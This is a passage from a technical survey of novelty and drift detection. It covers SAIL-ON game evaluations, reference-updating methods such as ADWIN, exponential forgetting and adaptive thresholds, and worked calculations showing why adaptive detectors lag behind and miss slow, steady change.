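The Monopoly results are the most detailed. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report an independent evaluation in which their agent played trials of 100 games against three copies of a simple rule-based player. The evaluators added one hidden novelty per trial, which could appear in any of the games. They used an older scheme with three types of novelty. Class novelties were new kinds of objects or actions, attribute novelties changed values such as rents, and representation novelties were changes such as moving properties around the board.

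The agent picks its move by estimating the value of the position one step ahead, using the current rents, dice and other properties of the game. Whenever it observes that one of these properties has changed, it uses the new one in its estimate. Below, "detection" refers to correctly detected trials, and "wins" refers to wins after the novelty.

| Novelty | Detection, this agent | Detection, best rival team | Wins, this agent | Wins, best rival team |
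|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
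| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent detected novelties well only when they changed values, many of which it can read directly from the game state. If the novelty was equally likely to arrive in any of the 100 games, a detector that ignored the games and signaled at the best possible rate would have scored about 30%, close to the agent's 32% on the harder representation novelties. A cautious detector that rarely signals can also score low, so the 32% does not show that the agent's detector is worthless, but it is not evidence of skill.

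The agent's win rate had little to do with how often it detected novelties. It missed two thirds of the hard representation novelties, yet won 82% of its games after them, more than it had won before any novelty. It detected 48% of the hard class novelties but won only 29% of its games after them. Hard class novelties were the only category in which a rival did better.

Two years later, several of the same researchers reported far better detection. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an external evaluation with more than 60 novelties, this time covering actions, interactions and relations, and at least 600 trials of 100 games. The agent detected novelty correctly in 100% of trials in eight of the nine combinations of novelty type and difficulty, and in 80% of trials with hard relation novelties.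 It had no false positives.

The Monopoly agent predicts the next state of the board from its knowledge of the rules and compares this with what happens. In one example, a player has $500 and pays the $50 fine to leave jail. The agent expects the player to have $450 left but observes $477. It then searches for the fine that would explain the difference, finds $23, and adopts this as the new rule. Most Monopoly rules are exact, so a single wrong sum proves that something has changed, while dice rolls and unfamiliar positions don't set off an alarm. The method can therefore reach zero false positives. A robot whose wheels slip a little differently on every floor can't make such exact predictions, so a single mismatch wouldn't prove a change.

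The missed 20% came from rules that the agent never triggered. One novelty forced players to develop all properties of a colour group together, but it showed up only if somebody owned the whole green group, one of the hardest to complete. If nobody did, the agent could not detect the new rule, however good its detector was.

The agent's NRP after the change was between 113% and 152%, which corresponds to winning about 74% to 99% of games, since the baseline won 65%. Its NRP before the change was already between 122% and 150%, so much of the score reflects skill at ordinary Monopoly. In a separate internal test, which better isolates the effect of handling novelty, the agent won 83% of games with action novelties, 82% with relation novelties and 90% with interaction novelties. Without its novelty handler, it won 76%, 68% and 73%.

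### OpenMIND and HYDRA

OpenMIND is also an agent that plans with explicit rules, and it played several games, including Angry Birds and a Minecraft-like game. When a plan fails or it meets an unknown kind of object, it forms hypotheses and tests them. In one trial, the novelty was an axe that reduced the effort of felling trees, but making the axe took more effort than it saved in a single game. The right response was to use an axe if one was available but not to make one.

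The program also has cruder fallbacks. If a fence blocks its way, it tries breaking fences, and if it sees no pigs while the game is still running, it shoots at anything. Musliner and colleagues found that such strategies work even when the agent has no explanation of what has changed. They also noticed that a little randomness in the agent's behaviour would overcome some obstacles without novelty detection.

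HYDRA, which Holder and colleagues also describe, adds vision and a monitor of its own behaviour to a planner. When events diverge from its expectations, it searches for changes to its model that would make its predictions match what it observes. Its developers tested it in CartPole, Angry Birds and the Minecraft-like game. They argue that a novelty often affects only a small part of such a model, such as the strength of gravity, so the agent can repair it with fewer observations than a learning system needs to start again. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, whose group overlaps heavily with HYDRA's, tested the idea on CartPole in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (2023) and report that it dealt with one class of novelties very quickly.

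These agents have a nearly fixed reference because they revise the model mainly when it fails. The 2021 Monopoly agent is a partial exception because it kept updating its estimate of how often each number comes up on the dice. If a die's bias grew slowly, that estimate would follow it with a lag.

### People and programs in Angry Birds

Gamage and colleagues applied one novelty of each of the eight types to five physical tasks, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, making 40 combinations. Each agent played 40 trials per combination, with 1 to 40 normal game levels followed by 40 novel ones in each trial. The 47 human volunteers, none of them experienced players, had shorter trials of 1 to 4 normal levels and 4 novel ones.

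People detected the novelty correctly in 96% of trials and needed 1.07 novel levels on average, where 1 is the best possible. They did worst, at 90%, on changes to what others do, such as a stronger upward push of air, which people can't see until they shoot a bird through it. The researchers measured detection in only four of the eleven programs. The best two, Datalab and Eagle's Wing, averaged about 45%, and Datalab took about eight novel levels to signal novelty.

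The percentages are not directly comparable because the trials differ in length. A person who sees at most four normal levels has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm than a program that sees up to 40. If each number of normal levels was equally likely, the best random detector would score about 40% in the programs' trials and 35% in the human ones. People scored far above that and the programs only slightly above, so the human advantage is real. The programs still did better than random guessing, which would have needed about 16 levels on average instead of eight. But they tracked only their own pass rate, which drops clearly only after several failures.

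Detection should have been easy here because Gamage and colleagues designed every novelty so that the old solution no longer worked. They note that an agent only had to check whether the old solution still worked. They left out trials that would test detection separately because they cared more about adaptation.

Seven of the programs received a message when the novelty arrived, so they did not need to detect it, but they still adapted badly. When the slingshot moved to the right-hand side, none of the seven passed any of the later levels, while people passed 97%. When gravity was reversed, the programs passed at most 1% and people passed 92%. The programs, including the adaptive ones, failed because they relied on a ready-made planner for the bird's flight, which assumed the old conditions and which they could not change.

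### The organisers' lessons

The first lesson Holder and colleagues draw, which fits all of these results, is that how well an agent reacted did not depend directly on how accurately it detected novelty. Some agents kept working because their method never relied on the thing that had changed. The organisers call such agents robust, and advise builders to balance the effort they spend on detecting novelty and on coping with it. They also found that describing the novelty, which the final phase required, did not much improve adaptation. In an internal test, Thai and colleagues' handler raised win rates by 7 to 17 percentage points, but it detects, describes and adapts in one package, so the test cannot show how much the description contributed.

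Interactive and perceptual domains turned out to be fundamentally different, since an agent in a game can look for information, while an image classifier depends on someone to supply the right labels. The organisers also found no way to measure in advance how difficult a task would be. The Monopoly table supports this, because both the agent and its best rival won more often after "hard" representation novelties than after "easy" ones.

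Robustness is useful when the goal is to win games, but it is less reassuring in an agent that uses novelty detection to decide whether to trust its reward. In SAIL-ON, an agent could miss a change without consequence because winning was still the goal. If the change had made winning the wrong goal, an agent that kept winning would have done the most harm.

### Every change was sudden

Holder and colleagues define open-world AI by "sudden and unannounced changes" that the agent must handle quickly. They assign slower change to the neighbouring field of continual learning, where they say change is typically more gradual and within the agent's abilities. Musliner and colleagues also treat novelty as detectable, sudden and persistent change. Yet the summary page for DARPA's *SAIL-ON* program names fluctuating weather among the conditions that troops face, and weather often changes gradually.

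None of the published protocols for Monopoly, Angry Birds or OpenMIND's trials includes a change that builds up from one instance to the next. The closest is a Monopoly novelty that varies from game to game, such as a number of dice drawn anew for each game, between three and five. But Kejriwal and Thomas specify that the distribution stays the same from the change to the end of the trial, so this is a sudden switch to a more variable world. Some of the eight types of novelty play out over time, such as chess pieces that slide forward every three turns, but the rule behind them takes effect all at once. The CartPole, ViZDoom, recognition and military tests may have differed in detail, and many novelties remained secret, but Holder and colleagues describe one method for the whole program, in which novelty begins at a single point.

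That single point of change makes detection easier. A detector gets a clean run of normal instances to learn from, then a jump, then dozens of instances of the same changed world to collect evidence from. The metrics also depend on the jump, because only it separates correct signals from false ones. A good SAIL-ON score is therefore no evidence that a detector would notice the same change if it came in small steps.

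### What a trial with slow change would need

Evaluators could start testing gradual change in CartPole by raising gravity 0.5% per instance after a normal phase. Gravity would double after 139 instances, although no two neighbouring instances would differ noticeably. A control trial would double gravity suddenly. If a detector caught the sudden doubling but missed the gradual one, the miss would be due to the speed of the change rather than its size.

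The evaluators would also have to decide when an alarm is correct. At the fifth instance, gravity has risen by about 2.5%, so an alarm there responds to a real change that probably makes no difference to performance. They could settle this beforehand by running the baseline agent at many fixed levels of gravity and treating the level where its performance drops by, say, a tenth as the start of the harm. An alarm before the change starts would then be a false positive, one between the start of the change and the start of the harm would be a useful early warning, and one after the harm starts would be late. The average delay should be measured from the start of the harm, not from the end of the change as in Cerqueira and colleagues' framework.

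Such a trial is long, so false alarms do more damage. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per instance has spoiled 18% of its trials after 200 normal instances. Some trials should also contain a slow change that never does harm, such as a fading background colour. Otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by reporting every drift, which would bring back the constant alarms in an open world.

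Mittag and colleagues already compared sudden and gradual faults in their spacecraft simulator, but their detectors had fixed references and the whole change took place within a single run. A SAIL-ON version of this comparison would let detectors re-fit over many instances. It would also keep the firewall and use it to hide the speed of the change from developers. Developers who knew that gravity would double in 139 instances could choose how much recent data to compare so that the rise stood out, but in an open world they wouldn't know how fast the change would be.

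## How detectors update their picture of normal

Methods for re-fitting a reference differ in which observations they add, which they drop, and when. Khan and Sadaoui divide them into passive methods, which update continually without testing for change, and active methods, which update when a test indicates a change.

### Updating all the time

The simplest passive method is a sliding window. The detector stores, for example, the last 1,000 observations and computes its mean and standard deviation from them alone. It scores each new observation against the window, then adds it and deletes the oldest one.

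Suppose the detector from section 1, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 3, monitors a cleaning robot's light sensor. A caretaker installs brighter lamps, which make no difference to the cleaning, and the readings jump by 4. With a fixed reference, 84% of readings now raise an alarm for as long as the lamps stay. With the window, a typical reading scores below 3 after only about 40 new readings. By then the window's mean has risen only to 0.16, but mixing old and new readings has raised the standard deviation to about 1.3. The standard deviation peaks at 2.2 after 500 readings, when the detector would let through anything between about −4.7 and 8.7. After 1,000 readings the old data are gone, and the detector is as sensitive as before, now around a mean of 4. The false alarms therefore stop early, but for several hundred readings the detector would also miss other changes.

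Gower-Winter and colleagues note that a short window reacts quickly, while a long one is more stable and is needed for slow drift, yet most detectors leave the choice to the user. KSWIN compares the whole distribution of the newest readings with that of older ones in the same window. Mavromatis, Sanchez-Mompo and colleagues (2022), in *LE3D*, a system for monitoring cheap sensors, report that KSWIN raises many false alarms when the window is long and the data follow a regular cycle. They get better results by limiting the newest part to about 30 readings.

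Exponential forgetting avoids the sharp edge of the window. The detector stores only a mean and a variance, and each new observation x moves both a little. A common form is

new mean = (1 − λ) × old mean + λ × x

new variance = (1 − λ) × old variance + λ × (x − old mean)²

where λ is a small number such as 0.01. At that setting, the weight of an observation halves every 69 steps. Nothing ever leaves completely, but after 1,000 steps an observation has less than a twenty-thousandth of its original weight. False alarms fall for the same reason as with the window, since the mean and the spread both adjust to what the sensor has been reading. If the readings keep moving in one direction, both kinds of reference trail behind them by a lag, which the next section works out.

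Scheduled re-training replaces the whole reference at fixed times, such as every night. The engineer can fit the new reference to only the latest batch or to all data so far. She can also base the schedule on what she knows about the data. For example, Gower-Winter and colleagues reset some of their models every month for ozone measurements and every season for weather. The reference stays fixed between updates, so when the data drift, alarms become more frequent towards the end of each period and drop after the update. An engineer could see the drift in this pattern if she plotted the alarms.

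### Updating after an alarm

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is probably the best-known active method. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (2007). Its window sets its own length, so users don't have to guess how fast the world changes. It works on observations scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. It adds the newest observation to the window.
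2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and computes the average of each part.
3. For each split, it computes how large a difference between the two averages chance could plausibly produce. Call this ε.
4. If the averages differ by more than ε at any split, it drops data from the old end and tests again, until no split shows such a difference.

In the version that programs use in practice,

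ε = √( (2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′)

Here σ² is the variance of the window, and m comes from the sizes of the two parts: 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. The user chooses δ, the tolerated risk of a false alarm, and the program divides it by the window's length to get δ′, because testing many splits gives chance many opportunities. With a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2) and δ = 0.002, the test requires these differences:

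| Older part | Newer part | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 1.26 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.027 |

With only ten new observations, as in the first row, the test can never raise an alarm, because values between 0 and 1 can't differ by 1.26. In the last row, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation is enough to raise one. ADWIN's window grows for as long as nothing changes, so it becomes more sensitive to small shifts over time. Mavromatis and colleagues say this is why it catches slow drift.

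A test this sensitive will also pick up changes that don't matter, such as the ageing lamps of section 2. ADWIN then deletes the older data, which removes the difference that set off the alarm, so a harmless change causes one or a few alarms instead of a permanent stream. The deletion also removes the record of how the world looked before the change.

A full reset starts the reference again from nothing or from a few recent observations. Khan and Sadaoui describe one example, the Early Drift Detection Method, which monitors a classifier by counting the predictions between consecutive errors. It adds twice the standard deviation of these counts to their average and records the highest total so far. If the average was 50 and the standard deviation 30 at the highest point, the recorded total is 110. When the current total falls below 95% of that (104.5), the method starts storing data. Below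 90% (99), it reports drift, resets the classifier and the recorded total, and can train a new classifier on the stored data.

Resets work well at stopping repeated alarms, but the new reference is estimated from few observations. With 25 observations, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 14%. If it is 14% too low, a threshold set at 3 standard deviations is actually at 2.58, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.27% to about 1%. A false alarm also does more harm in a detector that resets, because the reset discards a reference that was still good.

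The remaining method in this group instead re-fits only on observations that raised no alarm. This gate keeps faults and outliers out of the reference, so they can't shift its mean or widen its spread. Similarly, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) notes that many anomaly detectors set their thresholds from data without anomalies. A gate suits slow, harmless change because the readings pass and the reference follows them.

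Gating, which updates the reference only with readings that fall within the alarm threshold, does little to help with sudden changes. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, if new lamps raise the readings by 8, the gate admits only about one reading in 3.5 million, and the alarms continue until a person steps in. If the lamps raise the readings by 4, the gate admits about 16% of them, with an average near 2.5, and these gradually shift the reference to the new level. Gating also excludes extreme readings, so a detector that repeatedly re-fits its standard deviation on admitted data alone ends up with too small a value. This raises the false-alarm rate only from 0.27% to about 0.31% at a threshold of 3, but from 4.6% to nearly 15% at a threshold of 2.

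### Novelty scores that fade with training

Some detectors update themselves without anyone having chosen an update rule. Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed to reward agents for exploring, is a clear case. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on whatever the agent sees and learns to produce the same list. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two outputs:

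score = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The target's outputs are meaningless but always the same for the same input, so a television showing static doesn't keep the score high merely by being unpredictable. The score is high where the predictor has had little training. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on zeros mixed with one other digit, varying the proportion but not the total number of images, and measured the error on unseen images of the other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

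This helps with exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent that received no game score still found more than half the rooms, and it stopped repeatedly interacting with an object once the novelty had worn off.

In a detector that guards a designed reward, the same fading is a form of re-fitting, because the predictor's weights serve as the reference distribution and every observation it trains on changes them. A robot that passes lava every day would get a high novelty score on the first day and lower ones later, although nobody had decided that the reward could be trusted near lava. The method also updates its picture of normal in a second, less obvious way. Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each observation and divide by a running standard deviation before the networks receive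 it. If a camera image slowly brightens, this step can remove part of the change before it affects the score.

It is hard to tell what such a detector has forgotten, because it stores no list of observations. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that the bonuses become inconsistent across states, particularly after many updates to the predictor. An engineer can avoid these problems by freezing the predictor and the running averages at deployment, but the detector then has a fixed reference again and raises constant alarms.

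### Thresholds that hold a target alarm rate

A detector can also leave its novelty score alone and move the threshold. The best-known method of this kind comes from forecasting. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, want a range of values that contains the true outcome 90% of the time, even while the world changes. The forecaster computes how far off recent predictions were and makes the range wide enough to cover most of those errors. A number α(t) controls how many it may leave out. After each outcome, the program corrects this number:

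α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, 0.1 for a 90% range, and err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the miss rate settles at 10%.

Gibbs and Candès prove, without assumptions about the data, that after T steps the average miss rate differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ), where α₁ is the starting value and γ is the step size. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this bound is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 steps. The miss rate can be worse over short stretches, and their bounds for those relied on assumptions that *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes as unrealistic and removes.

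The same rule can steer a novelty detector's threshold, with alarms in place of misses. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses this version:

threshold(t+1) = threshold(t) + η × (alarm(t) − α)

where alarm(t) is 1 or 0 and η is the step size. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

share of steps with an alarm = α + (last threshold − first threshold) / (η × T)

This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any data. If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the second term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the alarm rate approaches α whether the world stays the same, improves or gets much worse.

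Suppose α is 1%, η is 0.05 and the score has a standard deviation of 1. Each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495, and each quiet step lowers it by 0.0005. If the score jumps by 1 and stays there, the detector raises about 20 extra alarms in total (1/0.05) and then returns to an alarm rate of 1%. Now suppose the score instead climbs by 0.00001 per step. Atarmla proves that a steady climb raises the alarm rate by its slope divided by η, here 0.0002, however far the score has already climbed. After a million steps, or 28 hours at ten steps a second, the score has risen by ten standard deviations. By then, a fixed threshold would have been raising an alarm at practically every step for many hours, while the steered detector has an alarm rate of 1.02%.

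An operator who checks whether the alarm rate is on target will find nothing wrong. If she assumes that alarms vary as much as coin tosses, she needs about 2.2 million steps to detect an excess this small at three standard deviations. Atarmla shows that the steered alarm rate varies much less than that because the rule corrects its own deviations, and a test that accounts for this would need only about 41,000 steps. These formulas assume independent noise, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a robot. The operator could more easily look at the threshold itself, which has risen from 2.3 to about 12.3.

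The rule also means something different in a novelty detector than in forecasting. Gibbs and Candès count misses by comparing predictions with actual outcomes, so a steady 10% miss rate is what the user wants, and wider ranges show that the predictions have become less certain. A detector without labels has only its own alarms to learn from, so an alarm rate of 1% shows little more than that the rule is working.

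### Detecting, adapting and telling someone

A system can detect a change, adapt to it, or report it to a person, and any of these can happen without the others. Nightly re-training adapts a model without detecting change, while a detector with a fixed reference raises alarms but never adapts. An adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learn from a stream of data, both detects and adapts, because it contains detectors that replace trees when they start to perform badly. It reports these replacements only if an engineer has set it up to do so.

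LE3D detects drift and classifies it in separate steps. Each device runs ADWIN, KSWIN and a third detector on a sensor's readings, and registers drift when at least two of them detect it. The device then compares its result with those of its neighbours. If several similar devices show the same drift, as when the temperature rises from night to day, the system classes it as natural. If only one sensor drifts, the system classes it as abnormal. Either way, it sends the decision to a central system where a person can inspect it. On real sensor data with artificial drifts added, Mavromatis and colleagues report a detection accuracy of up to 97%.

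Separating natural from abnormal drift is sensible for finding broken sensors, but it's the wrong way to check whether a designed reward still fits its environment. If a building changes from offices into a clinic, all the sensors may drift together, and LE3D would classify the change as natural. This change might be the most important one to detect for a cleaning robot whose reward assumes offices.

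Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, separate adapting from reporting more strictly. They study a service that answers questions by looking up documents, and whose operators keep replacing its parts. Their method recalibrates for each new version, but the evidence for an alarm accumulates across all versions and never resets. In their simulations, all 210 runs with a harmful shift raised an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 runs with a benign shift or no shift did. The method needs the correct answer to each question it counts, and an agent in the field doesn't have those answers.

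### The Window Dilemma

All of these tests compare two sets of data, which a person or an algorithm has to choose. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude from the steadily climbing stream in section 1 that nobody can choose the right split without already knowing how the data were generated. A split near the start describes the start well and the end badly, and a split near the end does the opposite. A detector's report of drift therefore describes a difference between the two chosen sets, which may or may not reflect a change in the world.

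They add that such reports are usually impossible to check, because real data have no labels marking when drift happened. Researchers often cite better predictions after an alarm instead, but this is weak evidence. Up to a point, detectors that raise more alarms tend to do better, and a simple explanation is that each alarm triggers re-training on fresh data, which helps whether or not anything had changed.

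To test this, Gower-Winter and colleagues ran 22 methods on 11 real or partly real data streams of 1,600 to 581,012 observations each. Every method predicted a label, then received the correct one to learn from. The table gives the accuracy of six methods on three of the streams, and their median rank over all 11.

| Method | When it updates | Insects, gradual change | Typing patterns | Weather | Median rank |
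|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, first 100 observations | Never | 19.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 14 |
| Random forest, latest batch | On a schedule | 58.4% | 81.7% | 72.1% | 4 |
| Random forest, all data so far | On a schedule | 55.0% | 82.3% | 79.1% | 3 |
| Single decision tree with the D3 detector | All the time, with a reset at each alarm | 51.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 9 |
| Aggregated Mondrian forest | After every observation, no detector | 57.5% | 88.7% | 76.4% | 3 |
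| Adaptive random forest | After every observation, with detectors | 58.7% | 87.4% | 78.1% | 2 |

Methods without a drift detector came first on eight of the 11 streams. The batch forests, which re-train on a schedule, beat the others on only three, but they had updated less often than the two stream forests. The strongest evidence for them comes from a second comparison, in which Gower-Winter and colleagues put all four forests on the same delayed schedule. The batch forest that kept all its data then beat both stream forests on eight streams, and on every stream the best of the four was one of the two batch forests.

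The results support regular updating fairly well, but they are weaker evidence about drift detectors than the paper's tone suggests. The adaptive random forest, which uses detectors, was the most consistent method under the normal schedule. The forest that never updated had seen only 100 observations, so its poor results may come partly from too little training rather than from drift. All these models also received the correct answers and aimed at accurate predictions, so an alarm had no value of its own. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that detection isn't pointless and that researchers should study where and how a stream changes, not only when. For an agent that guards its reward, the more relevant finding is that a model can keep up very well with a changing world without a detector, and so without anyone learning that the world has changed.

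### When continual updating is the right choice

Re-fitting is well justified when the change is harmless and the old reference is merely out of date. In tests by Gibbs and Candès, a fixed rule failed to cover the swings in the share price of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule's coverage stayed close to 90%. They showed only four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed rule clearly failed on them, but the adaptive rule did well on all 12. They also replayed the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west. Each change of time zone lowered the fixed rule's coverage but not the adaptive rule's. The change was harmless, since western counties differ from eastern ones.

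Dubey and Huo give a similar example. When operators replaced the model behind the question-answering service with a weaker one, re-calibrating on fresh data kept the miss rate at 8.9%, below the 10% target. With the previous model's calibration, the miss rate rose to 15.4%, because that calibration described a system that no longer existed.

An outdated reference can also hide sudden changes. Suppose the light sensor has drifted upwards by 2 standard deviations because of harmless ageing. With the fixed reference and a threshold of 3, about 16% of readings raise a false alarm, so the operator raises the threshold to 5 to reduce them. Then a blind jams shut, and the readings fall by 4 standard deviations, to 2 below their original level. Only about one reading in 700 now crosses the threshold. With a re-fitted reference, the detector would have followed the drift, kept its threshold at 3,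 and raised an alarm on 84% of readings straight away.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms also wear down trust in the whole system. An operator who no longer trusts the system gets no protection from it, even if it detects every anomaly.

All of these examples depend on someone knowing that the change was harmless, or on correct answers arriving later to confirm it. The sliding window, the forgetting factor and the steered threshold have neither source of information, so they would have adapted to the light readings just as smoothly if a fire had caused the slow rise.

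## Why an updated reference can miss slow change

When the world changes steadily, a reference that keeps forgetting old data lags behind it by a constant distance. This lag depends on how fast the world changes and how fast the detector forgets, not on how far the world has already moved. A slow enough change can therefore continue indefinitely while the detector raises hardly more alarms than expected by chance.

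### The lag of a forgetting reference

Let the mean of the observations rise by d at every step, and let the detector re-fit its own mean by exponential forgetting at rate a (the λ of section 4). At each step, the reference closes a fraction a of the gap between the two means, and the world adds d to it:

new gap = (1 − a) × old gap + d

The gap stops growing when the part that the reference closes, a × gap, equals d. Therefore

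lag = d / a

Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the threshold is 3, the true mean rises by d = 0.002 per step, and the reference updates at rate a = 0.02. The reference eventually lags the true mean by 0.1. The lag reaches half that size after 34 steps and 99% of it after about 230. From then on, a reading triggers an alarm if it is more than 2.9 standard deviations above the true mean or more than 3.1 below it. The alarm rate rises from 0.27% to about 0.28%.

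After 5,000 steps, the world has moved 10 standard deviations, and the detector has raised about 14 alarms, where chance alone would have produced 13 or 14. A detector with a fixed reference would have been raising alarms on half of its readings at step 1,500 and on nearly all of them by step 3,000. If the climb lasted a million steps, the re-fitted reference would still trail by 0.1 standard deviations.

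This calculation keeps the detector's standard deviation at 1. The formula in section 4 also re-estimates the variance from squared distances to the reference, so it includes the lag in the normal spread. With a lag of 0.1, the estimated standard deviation rises to about 1.005, which brings the alarm rate back to 0.27%. With a lag of 1, it rises to 1.41, the threshold rises to 4.24, and the alarm rate drops to 0.06%. Once the detector has settled, a steady climb of any speed therefore causes no more alarms than no change at all, and a fast climb causes fewer.

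The detector gives warning only at the start, before the spread has adjusted. Even when the climb is 0.1 per step, 50 times faster than in the example, it raises fewer than one alarm on average in the first 50 steps. These figures ignore random error in the estimates, which adds some false alarms whether or not the world is changing.

### Gates and cumulative sums

The gate in Section 4 re-fits the reference only on readings that raised no alarm. This makes little difference in a slow climb, because almost no reading raises one. In the example, the gate rejects fewer than three readings in a thousand. Most of these are high, so the reference follows the climb a little more slowly and the lag grows from 0.100 to about 0.103, but the alarm rate is still 0.28%.

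A gate that lets the reference learn only from readings within 3 standard deviations does help against faster change. With this gate, the reference can move by at most about 1.45 × a per step, or 0.029 here. If the world changes faster than that, the reference falls behind, the gate admits fewer readings, and the reference falls further behind until the alarms become permanent. The climb in the example would have to be about 14 times faster for this to happen.

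A cumulative-sum test is better suited to small, lasting shifts, because it adds up deviations that are individually too small to matter. It subtracts an allowance from each deviation to keep noise from accumulating, and it never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + deviation − allowance)

The test raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The usual allowance for catching a shift of 1 standard deviation is 0.5 standard deviations. With a fixed reference, the test would catch the climb in the example. The deviations would exceed the allowance after 250 steps, and with a limit of 10 the alarm would come at around step 350, when the world had moved only 0.7 standard deviations.

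Against the re-fitted reference, the average deviation stays at 0.1, so the total falls by 0.4 per step on average and keeps returning to zero. The total can grow steadily only if the lag exceeds the allowance, which happens when d is greater than 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, five times the speed in the example.

Change below that speed still has some effect on the test. A standard approximation for independent readings gives one false alarm about every 140,000 steps in a still world and one every 24,000 with a lag of 0.1, so 5,000 steps will most likely pass without an alarm. With a limit of 5, the interval would shrink from about 940 steps to 415. An operator might notice that alarms had become about twice as frequent, but their frequency would not increase as the world moved further from where it started.

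This test does take in evidence of the whole change. Each reading moves the reference by a times the reading's deviation, so the sum of all deviations equals the distance the reference has moved, divided by a. After 5,000 steps that sum is about 500, but the test has subtracted 2,500 in allowances. Without the allowance, the test would in effect limit the reference's total movement, which is one of the repairs in section 7.

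### Two windows side by side

Other detectors compare the average of the latest n readings with the average of the n readings before them. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce data, calls this a moving reference. The centres of the two windows are n steps apart, so a steady climb makes the averages differ by n × d. With a standard deviation of s, chance makes the difference vary by s × √(2/n). Dividing one by the other gives

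z = d × n^1.5 / (1.41 × s)

If readings climb by d = 0.002 per reading and the noise has standard deviation s = 1, windows of 50 readings give an expected score of z = 0.5, well below the threshold of 3. The expected score reaches 3 at n = 165 readings per window, where a single comparison has an even chance of raising an alarm. If the climb is half as fast, the windows must be 1.6 times as long to reach the same score.

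Slow drift needs the long windows mentioned in section 4 because its score grows with window length to the power of 1.5. Cutting the window from 165 readings to 50 divides the score for a slow climb by six, although a sudden jump of one standard deviation still produces a score of 5 with 50 readings.

With windows of 100 readings (z = 1.4), a detector would probably raise an alarm at some point because it repeats the comparison throughout the 5,000 steps. But even at n = 165, the two averages differ by only 0.33 standard deviations, and an operator who investigated might reasonably decide that this was harmless. The next alarm, several hundred steps later, would come from the same small difference.

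### ADWIN on a steady climb

ADWIN, the adaptive window from section 4, sets n automatically by growing its window until some split shows a difference that chance can't explain. In a steady climb, the averages of the two parts differ by half the window's length times d, wherever the split falls. The middle split needs the smallest difference to raise an alarm, so it raises one first.

Suppose an engineer maps a range of 16 standard deviations onto ADWIN's scale of 0 to 1 and sets the tolerated risk δ to 0.002. According to section 4's formula, ADWIN raises an alarm on the example's climb when its window holds about 1,000 climbing readings, over which the world has moved 2 standard deviations. If the climb is ten times slower, the window needs about 3,600 readings, but the world has moved only 0.7 standard deviations. ADWIN therefore takes longer to detect a slower climb, but the world moves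 less before the alarm.

Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) give the general rule in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*. For streams whose mean moves by at most b per step, they find that ADWIN's window grows to roughly b^(−2/3) readings. The mean can move by about b^(1/3) over such a window, and the error in ADWIN's estimate of the current mean is of the same order. A climb ten times slower should make the window about 4.6 times as long. The factor in the example is smaller because the second term of ADWIN's formula still matters at these lengths. They also remark that the analysis of false alarms and misses in Bifet and Gavaldà's original paper is, strictly speaking, incorrect.

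So ADWIN can detect the climb, but it deletes old data after each alarm. In the version that Komiyama and colleagues analyse, it discards the whole older part of the window, which leaves about 500 readings in the example. After another 500 steps, the window is long enough to trigger the next alarm. Over 5,000 steps, ADWIN raises about nine alarms, each for a difference of roughly one standard deviation, and none is based on comparing the present with the start. Versions that drop old data in smaller pieces raise alarms more often, but still for differences of about one standard deviation.

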